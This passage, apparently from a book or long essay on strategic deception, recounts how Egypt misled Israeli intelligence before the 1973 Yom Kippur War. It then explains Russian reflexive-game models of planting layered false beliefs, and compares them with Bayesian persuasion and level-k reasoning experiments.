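Israel's assumption that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers to destroy Israeli airfields went out of date in October 1972, when Sadat decided on a large war with a small objective. His army would take a strip 8 to 12 kilometres wide on the far bank of the canal and stay there, within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles, so it did not need to destroy the airfields. The Israelis knew that Egypt still lacked the bombers, but they wrongly believed it would wait for them. After Sadat's decision, each accurate report of Egyptian weakness in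 the air seemed to support the conclusion that Egypt would not attack, though this no longer followed. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) blames Israel's military leaders as much as its intelligence officers for missing the change in Sadat's aims.

### How Egypt fed the Concept

Israel had never published a formal security doctrine, so Sadat ordered a study of how Israelis thought about their security. His analysts relied largely on Israeli leaders' press interviews. There were many of these because an election was due in October 1973, and they included predictions about the chance of war. The Egyptians could learn from them that Israel's leaders thought Egypt had crippled itself by expelling its Soviet military advisers in the summer of 1972. Israeli planners also assumed that the Arab states could not coordinate an attack.

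A deception team then supplied news that agreed with these beliefs. It told Arab and foreign journalists that the army was short of weapons and maintained its equipment badly. In March 1973 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* quoted a *Washington Post* correspondent in Cairo, whose Egyptian sources had told him that the country's air defences were wide open and that renewing the war would be suicidal. The reports were believable partly because, according to Tovy, the army had been in a bad state for some months after the advisers left, before it improved.

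The team also spread rumours of a quarrel between Egypt and Syria, which made a joint attack seem less likely. Other articles urged the Arab oil producers to put pressure on the United States, and from June Sadat's speeches focused on diplomacy and the economy. Both suggested that Egypt had found another way to recover Sinai. Tovy cannot establish whether Egypt's talks with American officials were part of the deception. The Egyptian foreign minister did not know of the plan, and Sadat may have wanted the talks to succeed.

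The military preparations were harder to hide, so Egypt presented them as a routine exercise. Its army had held large manoeuvres every spring and autumn since 1968, and it scheduled the next one, Tahrir 41, for 1 to 7 October 1973. On 27 September it called up about 140,000 reservists. On 4 October it released many of them and announced that the rest would go home when the exercise ended. The release did little to weaken the assault, which depended on regular troops.

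For several weeks before the attack, Egyptian convoys carried bridging equipment to the canal, hid some of it there and drove back west in view of the Israelis. The orders for the exercise set the goal of conquering all of Sinai in seven days. Israeli analysts knew the scenario and thought the Egyptian army incapable of it, so the goal made the preparations look more like training. Egyptian units also sent unencrypted radio messages asking which soldiers wanted to make the pilgrimage to Mecca. On the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could still see men fishing and swimming in the canal.

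Egyptian division commanders learned the date of the attack only on 3 October, and brigade and battalion commanders on 5 October. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* takes its figure from testimony to the Agranat Commission about the situation on 4 October. An Israeli who listened in on such officers would have heard people who sincerely believed they were on an exercise.

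Sadat's planners could follow the deception's results in the Israeli press, but newspapers gave them much poorer feedback than the Allies had from reading German ciphers. Just before the attack, Marwan told the Mossad that the Egyptians were surprised by Israel's lack of response. They thought that either the Israelis did not understand what was happening, or they understood perfectly and were waiting to destroy the attackers.

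### What the false alarms did

An army massing on a border is normally a strong sign of war, but it becomes a weak one if the army also masses there in peacetime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of war in any autumn is 5 per cent, and that Egypt would certainly mass its army before attacking.

| How often Egypt masses its army in a peaceful autumn | Chance of war once it has massed |
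|---|---|
| 1 year in 20 | 51 per cent |
| 1 year in 2 | 10 per cent |
| Every year | 5 per cent |

An analyst who calculates correctly gets all three answers. In the last row, he learns nothing from seeing the army on the canal, although the same army alarmed him in the first row.

Alarms that came to nothing also improved the reputations of the people who had dismissed them. In November 1972, according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, told ministers that the chance of a canal crossing was "close to zero". Within weeks, news arrived that Sadat had postponed the plan.

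In April 1973 Israel received new warnings, this time of war around mid-May. The Israeli army went on an alert called Blue-White. It set up a new armoured division, moved emergency depots closer to the front and revised its plan for fighting on two fronts, all of which took time and money. As before, Zeira insisted that war was very unlikely, and none came.

Zeira's standing rose, but the outcome did not prove him right. Sadat may never have meant to attack in May, or he may have given up the plan because Israel was ready, in which case the alert prevented a war and Zeira was wrong. Tovy thinks it is unclear which happened. Israeli officers nevertheless concluded that Zeira had been right. In *Golda Meir the civilian who exposed Israel's lack of preparedness*, Shai writes that a second belief grew stronger that April, that Egypt and Syria were too afraid of Israel's army to start a big war.

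The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) compares these events to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The fable fits the exercises better than it fits the alarms of December and May, which may have been real plans that Sadat postponed. Either way, Egypt could exploit the results.

Repetition explains only part of the Israeli mistake, because the autumn exercise differed from the earlier ones. Ben-Zvi lists what military intelligence had noticed by 29 September: manoeuvres by whole divisions, the largest stocks of ammunition yet reported, and a much better radio network than an exercise required. On 1 October observers on the canal reported that Egyptian engineers were clearing minefields, building roads and preparing crossing points. Israel's analysts had seen none of these features in the many earlier Egyptian exercises, so that experience was no reason to ignore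 them.

### From Friday morning to Saturday afternoon

On Thursday 4 October, reconnaissance photographs showed an unprecedented build-up along the canal. That evening, Israel received reports that Soviet aircraft had arrived in Cairo and Damascus to take Soviet advisers' families home. Ben-Zvi writes that the airlift finally persuaded Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, that Egypt would attack as well as Syria. On Friday morning Dayan said at a meeting that the exercise was a cover.

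Zeira disagreed. He told the General Staff that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had come, according to minutes reported by Israel National News. But he still put the chance of war at "lower than low" (The Times of Israel, *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe*). The army put its regular forces on the highest alert but did not call up the reservists, according to Israel State Archives' *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014).

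A survey that Zeira's research division issued at this stage shows how the Concept worked. It listed the signs of an attack at length but judged the probability low, on the ground that Egypt's own estimate of the balance of forces had not changed. In Lefebvre's notation, with X for Egypt and Y for Israel, the division trusted an old Txy, its picture of how Egypt saw the situation, over what it could see for itself. Five of the division's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria now thought war certain or highly likely, but the generals and ministers who received the survey did not know that.

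That night Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, met Marwan in London. According to the translation of Zamir's report in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, Marwan said Egypt and Syria would attack on Saturday towards evening, and put the chance at 99 per cent. The Egyptians would build five or six bridges and advance about 10 kilometres. Before Egypt used its deception, Israel had received a report that a war might grow out of a large exercise. When Zamir's side reminded Marwan of that report, he replied that this was now happening.

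The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* recounts the next day almost hour by hour. Prime Minister Golda Meir learned of the warning by telephone at 3:50 a.m. According to the Agranat Commission, Zeira notified the army at about 4:30 a.m. that war would begin at 6 p.m.

At 8.05 Meir met her advisers. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted an extensive call-up and an air strike on Syria before the attack began. Dayan wanted a smaller call-up and no strike. Zeira still said of the Arabs, "They know they will lose", according to Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*. Meir sided with Elazar on the call-up but rejected the strike, because she expected to need American help and did not want the world to blame Israel for the war. Ben-Zvi calculates that she authorised the large mobilisation less than five hours before the fighting began.

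At 10.15 on 6 October, Golda Meir assured the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first. She wanted Egypt and Syria to know that she had discovered their plan, and hoped this might stop them. Washington passed her assurance to the Egyptians, who learned from it that they need not fear an Israeli strike before they attacked.

The cabinet met at noon, and Dayan told ministers to expect war at 18.00. Meir had just said it might come at 16.00 when the sirens sounded, at about 14.00. "So they did surprise us, after all," she said. Most of the reserve units had not yet mobilised, and the tanks near the canal were not in their planned positions.

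### The inquiry and the later evidence

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the failure to foresee the attack. Intelligence officers had clung to the Concept after it was obsolete. Zeira had no grounds for his absolute promise to give enough warning for an orderly mobilisation. His officers had explained away many specific warnings, reading the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise.

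Because commanders trusted the promise, they prepared no detailed plan for the regular army to hold both fronts alone. Military intelligence was the only body in Israel that assessed such information for the government, so the country depended on a single "filter", in Leonenko's later term, and commanders had no second opinion.

The commission recommended removing Zeira, his head of research Arye Shalev, and Elazar. It held that Elazar should have asked for a partial mobilisation at the beginning of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning. It cleared Dayan and Meir of direct responsibility, reasoning that they had followed their advisers.

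Israel has since released much of the record. For the fiftieth anniversary, the state archive put about 3,500 files online, according to The New Arab's *Israel releases records of 1973 war ahead of 50th anniversary* (2023). Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* notes that they include diaries from Meir's office that the commission never saw. The Mossad also published a book containing documents on Marwan's warnings. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Mossad Reveals Documents to Justify Failures of October War*, Israeli observers dismiss the book as self-praise. These releases are strong evidence of what Israelis knew and when, but much weaker evidence of what Egypt planned. For that, historians still depend on the memoirs of Egyptian officers, who had a success to celebrate.

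Middle East Eye's *Israel* (2023) notes that the new documents have not ended the argument about whose side Marwan was on. *Israel's Wars, 1947–1993* presents him as a double agent whom Sadat sent to London to mislead Zamir about the hour of the attack. Marwan did give the wrong hour, but he also gave the right day and a largely accurate plan of the crossing. He even suggested that Israel could perhaps stop the attack by publishing what it knew. An agent sent to protect the surprise is unlikely to have suggested this, since publication was the best way to ruin it.

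### Did the Israelis deceive themselves?

Many writers give Israeli error more weight than Egyptian skill. Military intelligence had formed the Concept before Egypt's deception team began work, and it defended the Concept against its own people. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an intelligence officer's superiors rebuked him for predicting a Syrian attack. Roger Merrick, a fairly junior analyst at the US State Department, was an outsider with less invested in the theory. In May 1973 he put the chance of war within six months at better than even, as The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown* recounts. He started from Sadat's aims, rather than from Egypt's capabilities as Zeira did, and reasoned that Sadat had run out of political alternatives.

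Uri Bar-Joseph's *Intelligence failure and the need for cognitive closure* (2003) looks for the cause in the need for cognitive closure, which is a desire for a firm answer and a dislike of remaining in doubt. This fits well with the Agranat Commission's description of Zeira as a brilliant, very self-confident officer who liked to act as the final judge of intelligence questions. Michael Handel, who published one of the first studies of the case in 1976, argued in a later article that the conditions and perceptions of Israel's decision-makers made the surprise inevitable. Merrick's memorandum and the five worried analysts suggest that "inevitable" is too strong.

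Ben-Zvi objects on different grounds, arguing that by Friday morning nearly all the leaders except Zeira expected war, and that their real mistake was to underestimate the Arab armies. Dayan's words on Saturday support him, since Dayan thought limited defensive measures would be enough at first. But Ben-Zvi dates Zamir's decisive warning to early Friday, while the released telegram describes a meeting later that day, which Meir heard about on Saturday. Elazar's request for an extensive call-up on Saturday morning, rather than on Friday, is also hard to explain on this view. His opinion of the Egyptian army can hardly have changed overnight, but he had become more certain that it would attack.

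Israel's self-deception does not rule out deception by Egypt, because a deceiver can reinforce a premise only if the target already holds it. It is harder to tell whether Israel would have mobilised in time if Egypt had massed its army without the cover of an exercise. The Syrian front allows a rough comparison, because Syria kept its plans secret but attempted a much simpler deception. Ben-Zvi finds that Dayan regarded war with Syria as imminent from 26 September but accepted the danger from Egypt only on the evening of 4 October. The cover may therefore have gained Egypt about eight days.

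The comparison is imperfect because Israeli villages stood close to the Syrian line, which gave Dayan more reason to worry about it, and because Syria had revealed its intentions by moving anti-aircraft missiles to the front. Recognising the danger also did not lead to a general call-up. Dayan reinforced the Golan, where the number of tanks rose from 70 to 188, and trusted the regular army to hold. Egypt's plan probably delayed the mobilisation, but Zeira's promise and Israel's low opinion of its enemies would have delayed it somewhat anyway.

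### Was the plan Soviet?

Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* credits the surprise to the Egyptian leadership. Tovy traces the plan to maskirovka, noting that the Soviet Union had disguised its invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 as manoeuvres, as Egypt did with its attack in 1973. Soviet officers had advised Egypt's army for years, so they may well have passed the method on. But the works Tovy cites for the connection are general studies of Soviet doctrine and practice, which show only a resemblance. An army that holds manoeuvres twice a year could have thought of the method on its own.

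No Egyptian planner is known to have used Lefebvre's theory of reflexive control, and Tovy never mentions it. Sadat had sent the Soviet advisers home months before he chose the limited war that the deception was meant to hide. In the last days before the attack, according to Marwan, the Soviet ambassador was still asking a Cairo newspaper editor what was going to happen.

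## Reflexive games in Russian control theory

Dmitry Novikov and Alexander Chkhartishvili, of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, define a reflexive game as one in which the players act on layered beliefs that may be false. Their 2003 book gave the first full account of their method for calculating what to show an opponent, which the planners of Fortitude and of the 1973 crossing had chosen by judgement. They added the payoffs and the decision rule missing from Lefebvre's algebra, so an initiator can calculate which beliefs to give the other players to get the best result for itself.

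### The tree of beliefs

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. The 12 measures the strength of demand, and the firms may be wrong about it or about each other's view of it.

Novikov and Chkhartishvili write θ for an uncertain quantity such as demand. θᵢ is what player i believes about it, θᵢⱼ is what i thinks j believes, and θᵢⱼₖ is what i thinks j thinks k believes. The first index identifies the player who holds the belief, so θ₂₁ is what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes. In Lefebvre's notation, the last letter identifies the holder. The whole tree of these beliefs is called the awareness structure. If demand is common knowledge, every entry in the tree is 12.

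The branch that starts at θ₂₁ describes firm 1 as firm 2 imagines it. Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018), in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*, call such an imagined player a phantom agent. It exists only in firm 2's mind, but it affects the market because firm 2 chooses its own output in response to the phantom rather than the real firm 1.

An informational equilibrium gives every agent, real or phantom, an action that is a best response to what that agent expects:

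xₛᵢ ∈ arg max fᵢ(θₛᵢ, xₛᵢ₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₛᵢₙ)

Here fᵢ is player i's payoff, and the maximum is over its own action, xᵢ. The string of indices s is empty for a real player and, for a phantom, identifies who is imagining it. The definition also requires the tree to have a finite number of different branches, and agents with identical beliefs to act identically. When everything is common knowledge, the phantoms match the real players and the result is a Nash equilibrium.

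### A planted belief in a market with two firms

A firm that believes demand is θ and expects its rival to make y units does best by making (θ − y)/2 units. If it is common knowledge that demand is 12, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose firm 1 lets firm 2 find an overly optimistic sales forecast. Firm 2 still knows that demand is 12, but it now believes firm 1 thinks it is common knowledge that demand is 18. In the tree, θ₂ is 12, while θ₂₁, θ₂₁₂ and everything below them are 18.

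The calculation starts with the phantom firms, which take 18 to be common knowledge and each make a third of it. Firm 2 therefore expects firm 1 to make 6, and makes (12 − 6)/2 = 3 itself. Firm 1 knows this, so it makes its best response, (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5. The price is 4.5 and firm 1 earns 20.25.

Firm 2 earns 13.5 instead of the 9 it expected, but it also sees that firm 1 produced 4.5 instead of 6, which gives it a reason to doubt the forecast. In *Reflexive games*, Chkhartishvili (2008) studies how unexpected results change players' beliefs and, in turn, their actions in the next round.

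Firm 1 can avoid this by making 6, as firm 2 expects. The price falls to 3 and firm 1 earns 18. This is 2.25 less than it could earn this season, but if it took the extra 2.25 and firm 2 went back to making 4, firm 1 would earn 2 less in every later season.

The size of the lie also matters, as the next table shows.

| Demand that firm 1 supposedly believes in | Output firm 2 expects from firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Firm 1 earns with its best response | Firm 1 earns by making what firm 2 expects |
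|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 18 | 6 | 3 | 20.25 | 18 |
| 24 | 8 | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| 36 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

If the market lasts one season, firm 1 should choose 36. Firm 2 then expects a flooded market and produces nothing, leaving firm 1 with a monopoly. If firm 1 has to keep meeting firm 2's expectation, no lie earns more than 18. Firm 1 would earn the same amount without deception if it could publicly commit to an output before firm 2 chose.

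### When a false belief lasts

Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2005), in *Stability of information equilibrium in reflexive games*, call an equilibrium stable if every player, real or phantom, observes the result it expected. What a player observes might be the outputs, the price or only its own profit. If wᵢ is the observation that player i makes, the condition is

wᵢ(θₛᵢ, xₛᵢ₁, …, xₛᵢ, …, xₛᵢₙ) = wᵢ(θₛ, xₛ₁, …, xₛᵢ, …, xₛₙ)

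The left side is what the agent expects to see, and the right side is what it actually sees. If the agent is a phantom, the right side is what the player imagining it would expect it to see.

Full stability fails in the duopoly even if firm 1 makes 6. Firm 2 imagines a firm 1 that expects firm 2 to make 6 as well, but firm 2 has made 3. The imagined firm 1 should be surprised and change its plans. If the real firm 1 does not change its plans, a careful firm 2 will start to wonder why.

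A different lie would avoid that problem. Suppose firm 2 thinks that firm 1 believes in a demand of 15, and that the two firms know they disagree. The phantom expects 3 from firm 2 and makes (15 − 3)/2 = 6. Firm 2 expects 6 and makes 3. If firm 1 then makes 6, both firms and the phantom see the outputs they expected. But if the firms can also see the price, the phantom should notice that the price is 3, not the 6 it expected.

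Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2004) prove in *Прикладные модели информационного управления* that if players see one another's actions, and a player with a different belief would always act differently, then an equilibrium is stable only if everyone is right about what everyone else believes. The duopoly meets these conditions as long as both firms produce something, because a firm's output then reveals what it thinks demand is.

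The defender with the dummy guns does not meet this condition. If the attack came in the south, the defender would put its reserve there whether or not the northern guns were real, so the attacker cannot tell from the reserve's position that they are fake. The attacker also gains exactly what it expected, so the deception is fully stable. A false belief is therefore safest for the initiator when the initiator's best action would be the same if the belief were true.

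A stable equilibrium is "true" if the players would still be in equilibrium with the facts as common knowledge, and "false" otherwise. The dummy guns produce a false one, because an informed attacker would go north. Players can be mistaken even in a true equilibrium, as an example adapted from the 2004 book shows. Three firms share a market. Firm 1 has no costs, while firms 2 and 3 each pay 2 per unit. Firms 2 and 3 each wrongly believe it is common knowledge that their two rivals pay 1 per unit. Each firm sees only the combined output of the other two. Firm 2 makes 2 units and expects its rivals to make 3 each. Firm 1 actually makes 4 and firm 3 makes 2, so firm 2 sees the total of 6 that it expected. No firm would change its output if the true costs were common knowledge, so the equilibrium is true.

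This happened because every stable equilibrium is true when each player's payoff depends only on its own characteristics, its own action and what it observes of the others. In the book's model of corruption, for example, officials observe the average level of bribery. Changing their beliefs about one another cannot move that level to a new stable value, so an anti-corruption campaign that relied on doing so would have no lasting effect.

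People who work together can get stuck in a false equilibrium. Novikov (2005), in *Game-Theoretical Models of Team Building*, concludes that a team can be stable even when its members have false beliefs about each other, provided that the beliefs are consistent. Suppose two equally able workers divide a job in proportion to ability, and both wrongly believe that the second is twice as able as the first. The first does a third of the work and the second does two thirds. The job gets done and each sees the other do the expected share, so the unfair division can continue indefinitely.

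Novikov and Chkhartishvili also state that false equilibria are impossible under the conditions of their general result, but an example in the same book contradicts this. Two players both take it to be common knowledge that they are in a game where cooperating is best, but in fact each would gain by cheating. They cooperate, and each gets the expected payoff of 2. Had they known the truth, both would have cheated and got 1. Both players are right about each other's beliefs but wrong about the game. The general result rules out players being deceived about each other, but not a mistake they share.

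### The initiator's problem

The initiator, whom Novikov and Chkhartishvili call the principal, looks for the awareness structure I that gives it the best outcome:

max over I of min over x in X(I) of Φ(x, I)

X(I) is the set of actions that the real players might choose in equilibrium with those beliefs. Φ is the initiator's payoff, from which it can subtract the cost of planting the beliefs. If there are several equilibria, a cautious initiator assumes the worst one, so it takes the minimum. This is the principle of guaranteed results that Lefebvre's critics defended in 1963. A more optimistic initiator uses the maximum instead. Either may also require stability, which rules out the lie of 36 in the duopoly.

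Novikov and Chkhartishvili call all of this informational control, which covers most of what Lefebvre meant by reflexive control. They use "reflexive control" only for messages about what other players believe, such as the forecast that firm 1 planted, which did not change firm 2's own view of demand. They call messages about the world itself informational regulation. For example, if firm 1 had told firm 2 that demand was 9, and firm 2 had taken this to be common knowledge, firm 2 would again have produced 3. However, firm 2 can probably check demand more easily than its rival's beliefs.

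An active forecast predicts a result that depends partly on what the players do, and they use it to infer what they don't know. Suppose neither firm knows the demand and both trust an agency that forecasts a price of 5. They know that the equilibrium price is a third of demand, so they infer a demand of 15 and each produce 5 units. If demand is actually 12, the price will be 2. Only a forecast of 4 would come true, so the agency could not keep issuing false forecasts for long.

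Telling people what others believe can greatly change their decisions. The 2004 book describes a panel of three experts who think the right answer is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. The panel's decision is the average of the numbers they report, and each expert wants it to match his own opinion. The organiser wants 0.8. He persuades the first expert that the other two favour 0.2, that they think he does too, and that this is common knowledge. The first expert expects them to report 0.2, so he reports 0.8 to pull the average up to 0.4. The organiser tells the second and third experts the same story, but with 0.35 and 0.5 respectively in place of 0.2. All three report 0.8, and the panel appears unanimous. The trick will probably work only once, because each expert sees a result he did not expect.

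Chkhartishvili's 2013 lecture includes an example with real data from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. A company offered imported beef to supermarket buyers. Those who were also told that supplies would soon shrink ordered twice as much as those who heard only the usual offer. Those who were told, in addition, that few others knew about the shortage ordered six times as much. Chkhartishvili reproduces the sixfold figure by assuming that the last group thought a fifth of all buyers knew. They would then have expected only a fifth of the usual competition next season and stocked up for it. This explanation is plausible, but the lecture gives no evidence that the buyers had a fifth in mind, and the result depends entirely on that assumption.

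The theory also leaves out much of what makes deception hard. Novikov and Chkhartishvili assume that the initiator can give the players any beliefs from some permitted set, and explicitly set aside how it would convince them, whereas the planners of Fortitude spent most of their effort convincing the Germans.

M. I. Geraskin's 2025 model, described in Novikov's 2026 survey of the field, does include a way to plant the belief. The model concerns how a firm thinks its rivals will react. Geraskin (2024), in *Объемные предположительные вариации в играх олигополии*, defines a conjectural variation as the change a firm expects in a rival's output when it makes one more unit. In the duopoly, if firm 2 expects firm 1 to give up half a unit for every unit firm 2 adds, firm 2 makes 6 units, and firm 1 makes 3 and earns 9. Firm 1 would prefer firm 2 to expect it to give up only a quarter of a unit.

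In Geraskin's model, the others create this belief by reacting for one period as though they held a "phantom" conjecture of their own, equal to −1/S − 2, where S is the conjecture they want the target to adopt. For S = −1/4, the phantom conjecture is 2, so firm 1 has to react as if it expected firm 2 to add two units for each unit firm 1 adds. If firm 2 draws the intended conclusion and firm 1 then returns to its ordinary best response, firm 2 produces 4.8, firm 1 produces 3.6, and firm 1 earns 12.96. But firm 2 can discover its mistake by changing its output again and seeing firm 1 cut its own by half a unit.

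### How many layers are worth planting

An initiator could try to influence what firm 2 thinks firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks, and so on. To find out whether this is worthwhile, Novikov and Chkhartishvili first collect every action a player might take if the players held any permitted beliefs about the world and knew each other's beliefs. Next they collect the best responses to those actions, then the best responses to these, and so on. The collection can never shrink, and if it never grows either, they call the players' reflexive mappings stationary, and deeper beliefs cannot produce new behaviour.

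The duopoly is stationary for a suitable range of beliefs. If all plausible beliefs put demand between 12 and 18, two firms that openly disagree within this range each produce between 2 and 8. The lowest best response to such outputs is (12 − 8)/2 = 2 and the highest is (18 − 2)/2 = 8, so the range of outputs stays the same. However many layers firm 1 adds to its lie, it cannot get firm 2 to produce less than 2.

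For two-person games with stationary mappings, Novikov gives two as the highest rank worth using. His lecture slides, *Теория рефлексивных игр*, state that a tree of depth two, or rank one, is enough. The two limits may differ only in how they are counted, since the 2004 book defines a player's rank as one less than the depth of his tree.

Other games also have a limit beyond which higher ranks are useless. In one model, a helicopter searches for a submarine, and the two sides may disagree about the range at which the helicopter can detect it. Ranks above three are useless to the helicopter, and ranks above two are useless to the submarine. When each side in a two-person game chooses from n actions, thinking about the opponent's reasoning beyond rank n is useless because the recommended actions start to repeat.

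Without stationarity, the depth of reasoning can matter a great deal. The slides give a game in which player 1's best response is 4θx(1 − x), where x is player 2's action, and player 2 copies the action it expects from player 1. Suppose θ is 1 in the upper layers of the tree, and the phantoms at the bottom take θ = 0.75 to be common knowledge. Adding layers two at a time changes player 1's action from 0.67 to 0.89, 0.40, 0.96 and 0.17. An initiator who misjudged the depth of the target's reasoning by two layers could not predict the target's action.

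Economists have also found games in which there is no limit to the depth that matters. In the "email game", players who have confirmed a fact to each other any finite number of times still act differently from players for whom it is common knowledge. Novikov argues that such results do not contradict his, because they rest on different conditions, but says that nobody has found the exact boundary between the two sets of conditions.

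The slides also suggest a psychological reason for a maximum rank of two. A person can keep about seven things in mind at once, and the imagined actions and the links between them soon exceed that number. This argument is rough, since a staff officer can write the layers down.

### Certainty, doubt and Bayesian games

Lefebvre published his first ideas on reflexive games two years before the economist John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games, which became the standard way to model players with different information. In Harsanyi's model, each player has private information, called a type, and assigns probabilities to the other players' types. These probabilities usually come from a common prior, a single distribution that all players know and accept before they learn their private information.

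The deception in the duopoly is impossible under a common prior. Firm 2 is certain that demand is 12 and that firm 1 is certain it is 18. Firm 2 could not have reached those beliefs if both firms had begun with the same probabilities and updated them correctly. Reflexive games drop the common prior, so players can hold false and incompatible beliefs.

Reflexive games are a kind of Bayesian game, and Chkhartishvili showed how to translate their belief trees into Bayesian terms. A tree with finitely many branches becomes a game with no common prior in which every type is certain of its beliefs. The tree's informational equilibria are ordinary Bayesian equilibria of that game. The Moscow theory therefore adds no new principle of rational choice. Its advantage is that an initiator can solve the model with a few lines of algebra, as in the duopoly. A general model of layered beliefs exists, but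 Novikov and Chkhartishvili consider it too cumbersome for specific problems.

The basic model stays simple by assuming that agents are certain of their beliefs. Chkhartishvili later introduced multiple awareness structures, in which an agent has a list of worlds it considers possible and chooses the action with the best worst-case result. Suppose firm 2 is unsure whether firm 1 takes 12 or 18 to be common knowledge, so it expects firm 1 to make either 4 or 6. The worst case is 6, so firm 2 makes 3, as it would if it were certain that firm 1 took 18 to be common knowledge. To influence a firm this cautious, firm 1 only has to make the false belief seem possible. A firm that gave the two cases equal weight would expect 5 on average and make 3.5.

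Observations then remove worlds from the list. If firm 2 sees an output of 4, it rules out the world in which firm 1 believes in 18. If it sees 4.5, neither world fits, so the list is empty and the theory needs a separate rule for what the firm should believe next.

A further extension lets players be wrong about who is playing. In one example, a bus driver does not know whether there is a child on the road ahead, and the child does not know whether a bus is coming. When the driver sounds the horn, the child learns about the bus, but the driver learns nothing about the child. An initiator could use such a model to make an opponent believe in a competitor who does not exist, or to hide a real one. Auction organisers already invent competitors when they place fake bids.

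### Senders who commit themselves

Bayesian persuasion, part of what economists call information design, also deals with someone who chooses what others will know. The sender announces in advance what it will say in each possible situation and has to stick to it. The receiver uses this rule and the prior probabilities to interpret each message.

An example in Chkhartishvili's lecture helps compare the two approaches. A quantity θ is 1, 3 or 7 with equal probability, and only the initiator knows which. The target chooses a number x, and its best choice is the average of the values it considers possible. Suppose the initiator wants x to be as high as possible.

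If the target believes whatever it hears and never finds out the truth, the initiator always says 7 and gets 7. If the target believes the message but later sees the result, a stable message must include the true value. The initiator then says "1 or 7" when θ is 1, "3 or 7" when it is 3, and "7" when it is 7. It gets 4, 5 and 7, an average of about 5.3. Every message is true, but the messages still mislead a target who does not ask why the initiator chose them.

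A target who knows the rule will realise that "1 or 7" always means 1. Whatever rule the initiator commits to, such a target's choices will average 11/3, the average of θ. The initiator can still gain if it cares about something other than the average. If it only needs x to be at least 5, it can promise to say "1" when θ is 1 and "3 or 7" otherwise. The target then chooses 5 two times out of three. If the initiator always revealed θ exactly, the target would choose at least 5 only when θ was 7, one time in three.

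Chkhartishvili has a version of this too, called concordant control, in which the target knows that someone is trying to influence it and trusts the messages anyway. But most of the Moscow theory deals with credulous targets. Novikov notes that these targets accept a message without working out why the initiator sent it, and that the main constraint on the initiator is stability, if it wants the beliefs to last. Persuasion theory therefore better describes a central bank, which has a published policy and a reputation to protect, while reflexive games come closer to describing Garbo's reports.

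Novikov heads the Moscow institute and is comparing his own school with its rivals, but he acknowledges that his school published nothing on Bayesian persuasion between 2020 and 2026. He also finds that economists are moving closer to his school's approach. In some of their recent models, senders keep their commitments only some of the time, or senders and receivers start from different priors. In others, receivers update their beliefs incorrectly. None of these models allows the layers of false beliefs about others' beliefs that firm 1 used to get firm 2 to cut its output.

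## Level-k reasoning, cognitive hierarchies and hypergames compared with ranks of reflexion

The players in Moscow's reflexive games may hold false beliefs, but they work out everything that follows from them. Most people stop reasoning much earlier, and since the 1990s economists have been measuring how far they get. An initiator needs to know how far its target reasons, because a premise that the target never thinks about cannot change its decision.

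### Level-k and the guessing game

A level-k model sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and theorists usually assume it chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best response to level-1 players, and so on. Players above level 0 are rational given their beliefs, but they believe all the others reason exactly one step less than they do.

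Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, measured these steps with a contest. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player names 33. A level-2 player expects 33 and names 22, and players at the next two levels name 15 and 10. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

Nagel's subjects played four rounds in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) a round. In the first round, the average number was about 37. Almost half the players chose numbers close to 33 or 22, no more than a tenth reasoned three or more steps, and nobody chose 0.

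Somebody might name 33 without any reasoning, so Nagel also ran the contest with other fractions. When the target was half the average, one step of reasoning led to 25 and two steps to 12.5, and choices again clustered around those numbers.

The best number to name in the two-thirds contest was about 25, which is closest to the level-2 answer. A player who worked out the equilibrium and named 0 would have lost to players who reasoned less.

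The numbers fell in later rounds, but Nagel found no sign that people were reasoning more deeply. They started from the last round's average instead of from 50, and the most common choice was still about two steps below it. An initiator who can influence what the target saw last time can therefore influence where its reasoning starts. Some of Nagel's subjects tried this in a version with a target of four thirds of the average, where the numbers climb towards 100. They wrote that they had chosen low numbers to pull the average back down. Novikov and colleagues describe models of such "teaching", in which a player who knows that the others learn from experience acts so that they learn something that benefits him.

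Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, used games in which two players each choose one of three actions. The following game, with invented payoffs, shows how such a choice can reveal a level:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Play B | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Play C | 10 | 70 | 50 |

A level-1 player expects a random choice and plays A, which has the highest average payoff. A level-2 player expects A and plays B. A level-3 player expects B and plays C. An equilibrium player also plays C, because C is the best response to itself, so a choice of C doesn't show which of the two made it. Experimenters have to pick their games carefully to avoid this overlap. According to *The Experiments*, a description of two later experiments of this kind, only 5 of the 15 games in the 1994 experiment had a different answer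 for each of the three levels under study.

Stahl and Wilson proposed five types of player with limited rationality, who differ in how they model the other players and how reliably they find the best choice given that model. They found evidence for these types and against a type that correctly anticipates what everyone else will do.

### The cognitive hierarchy

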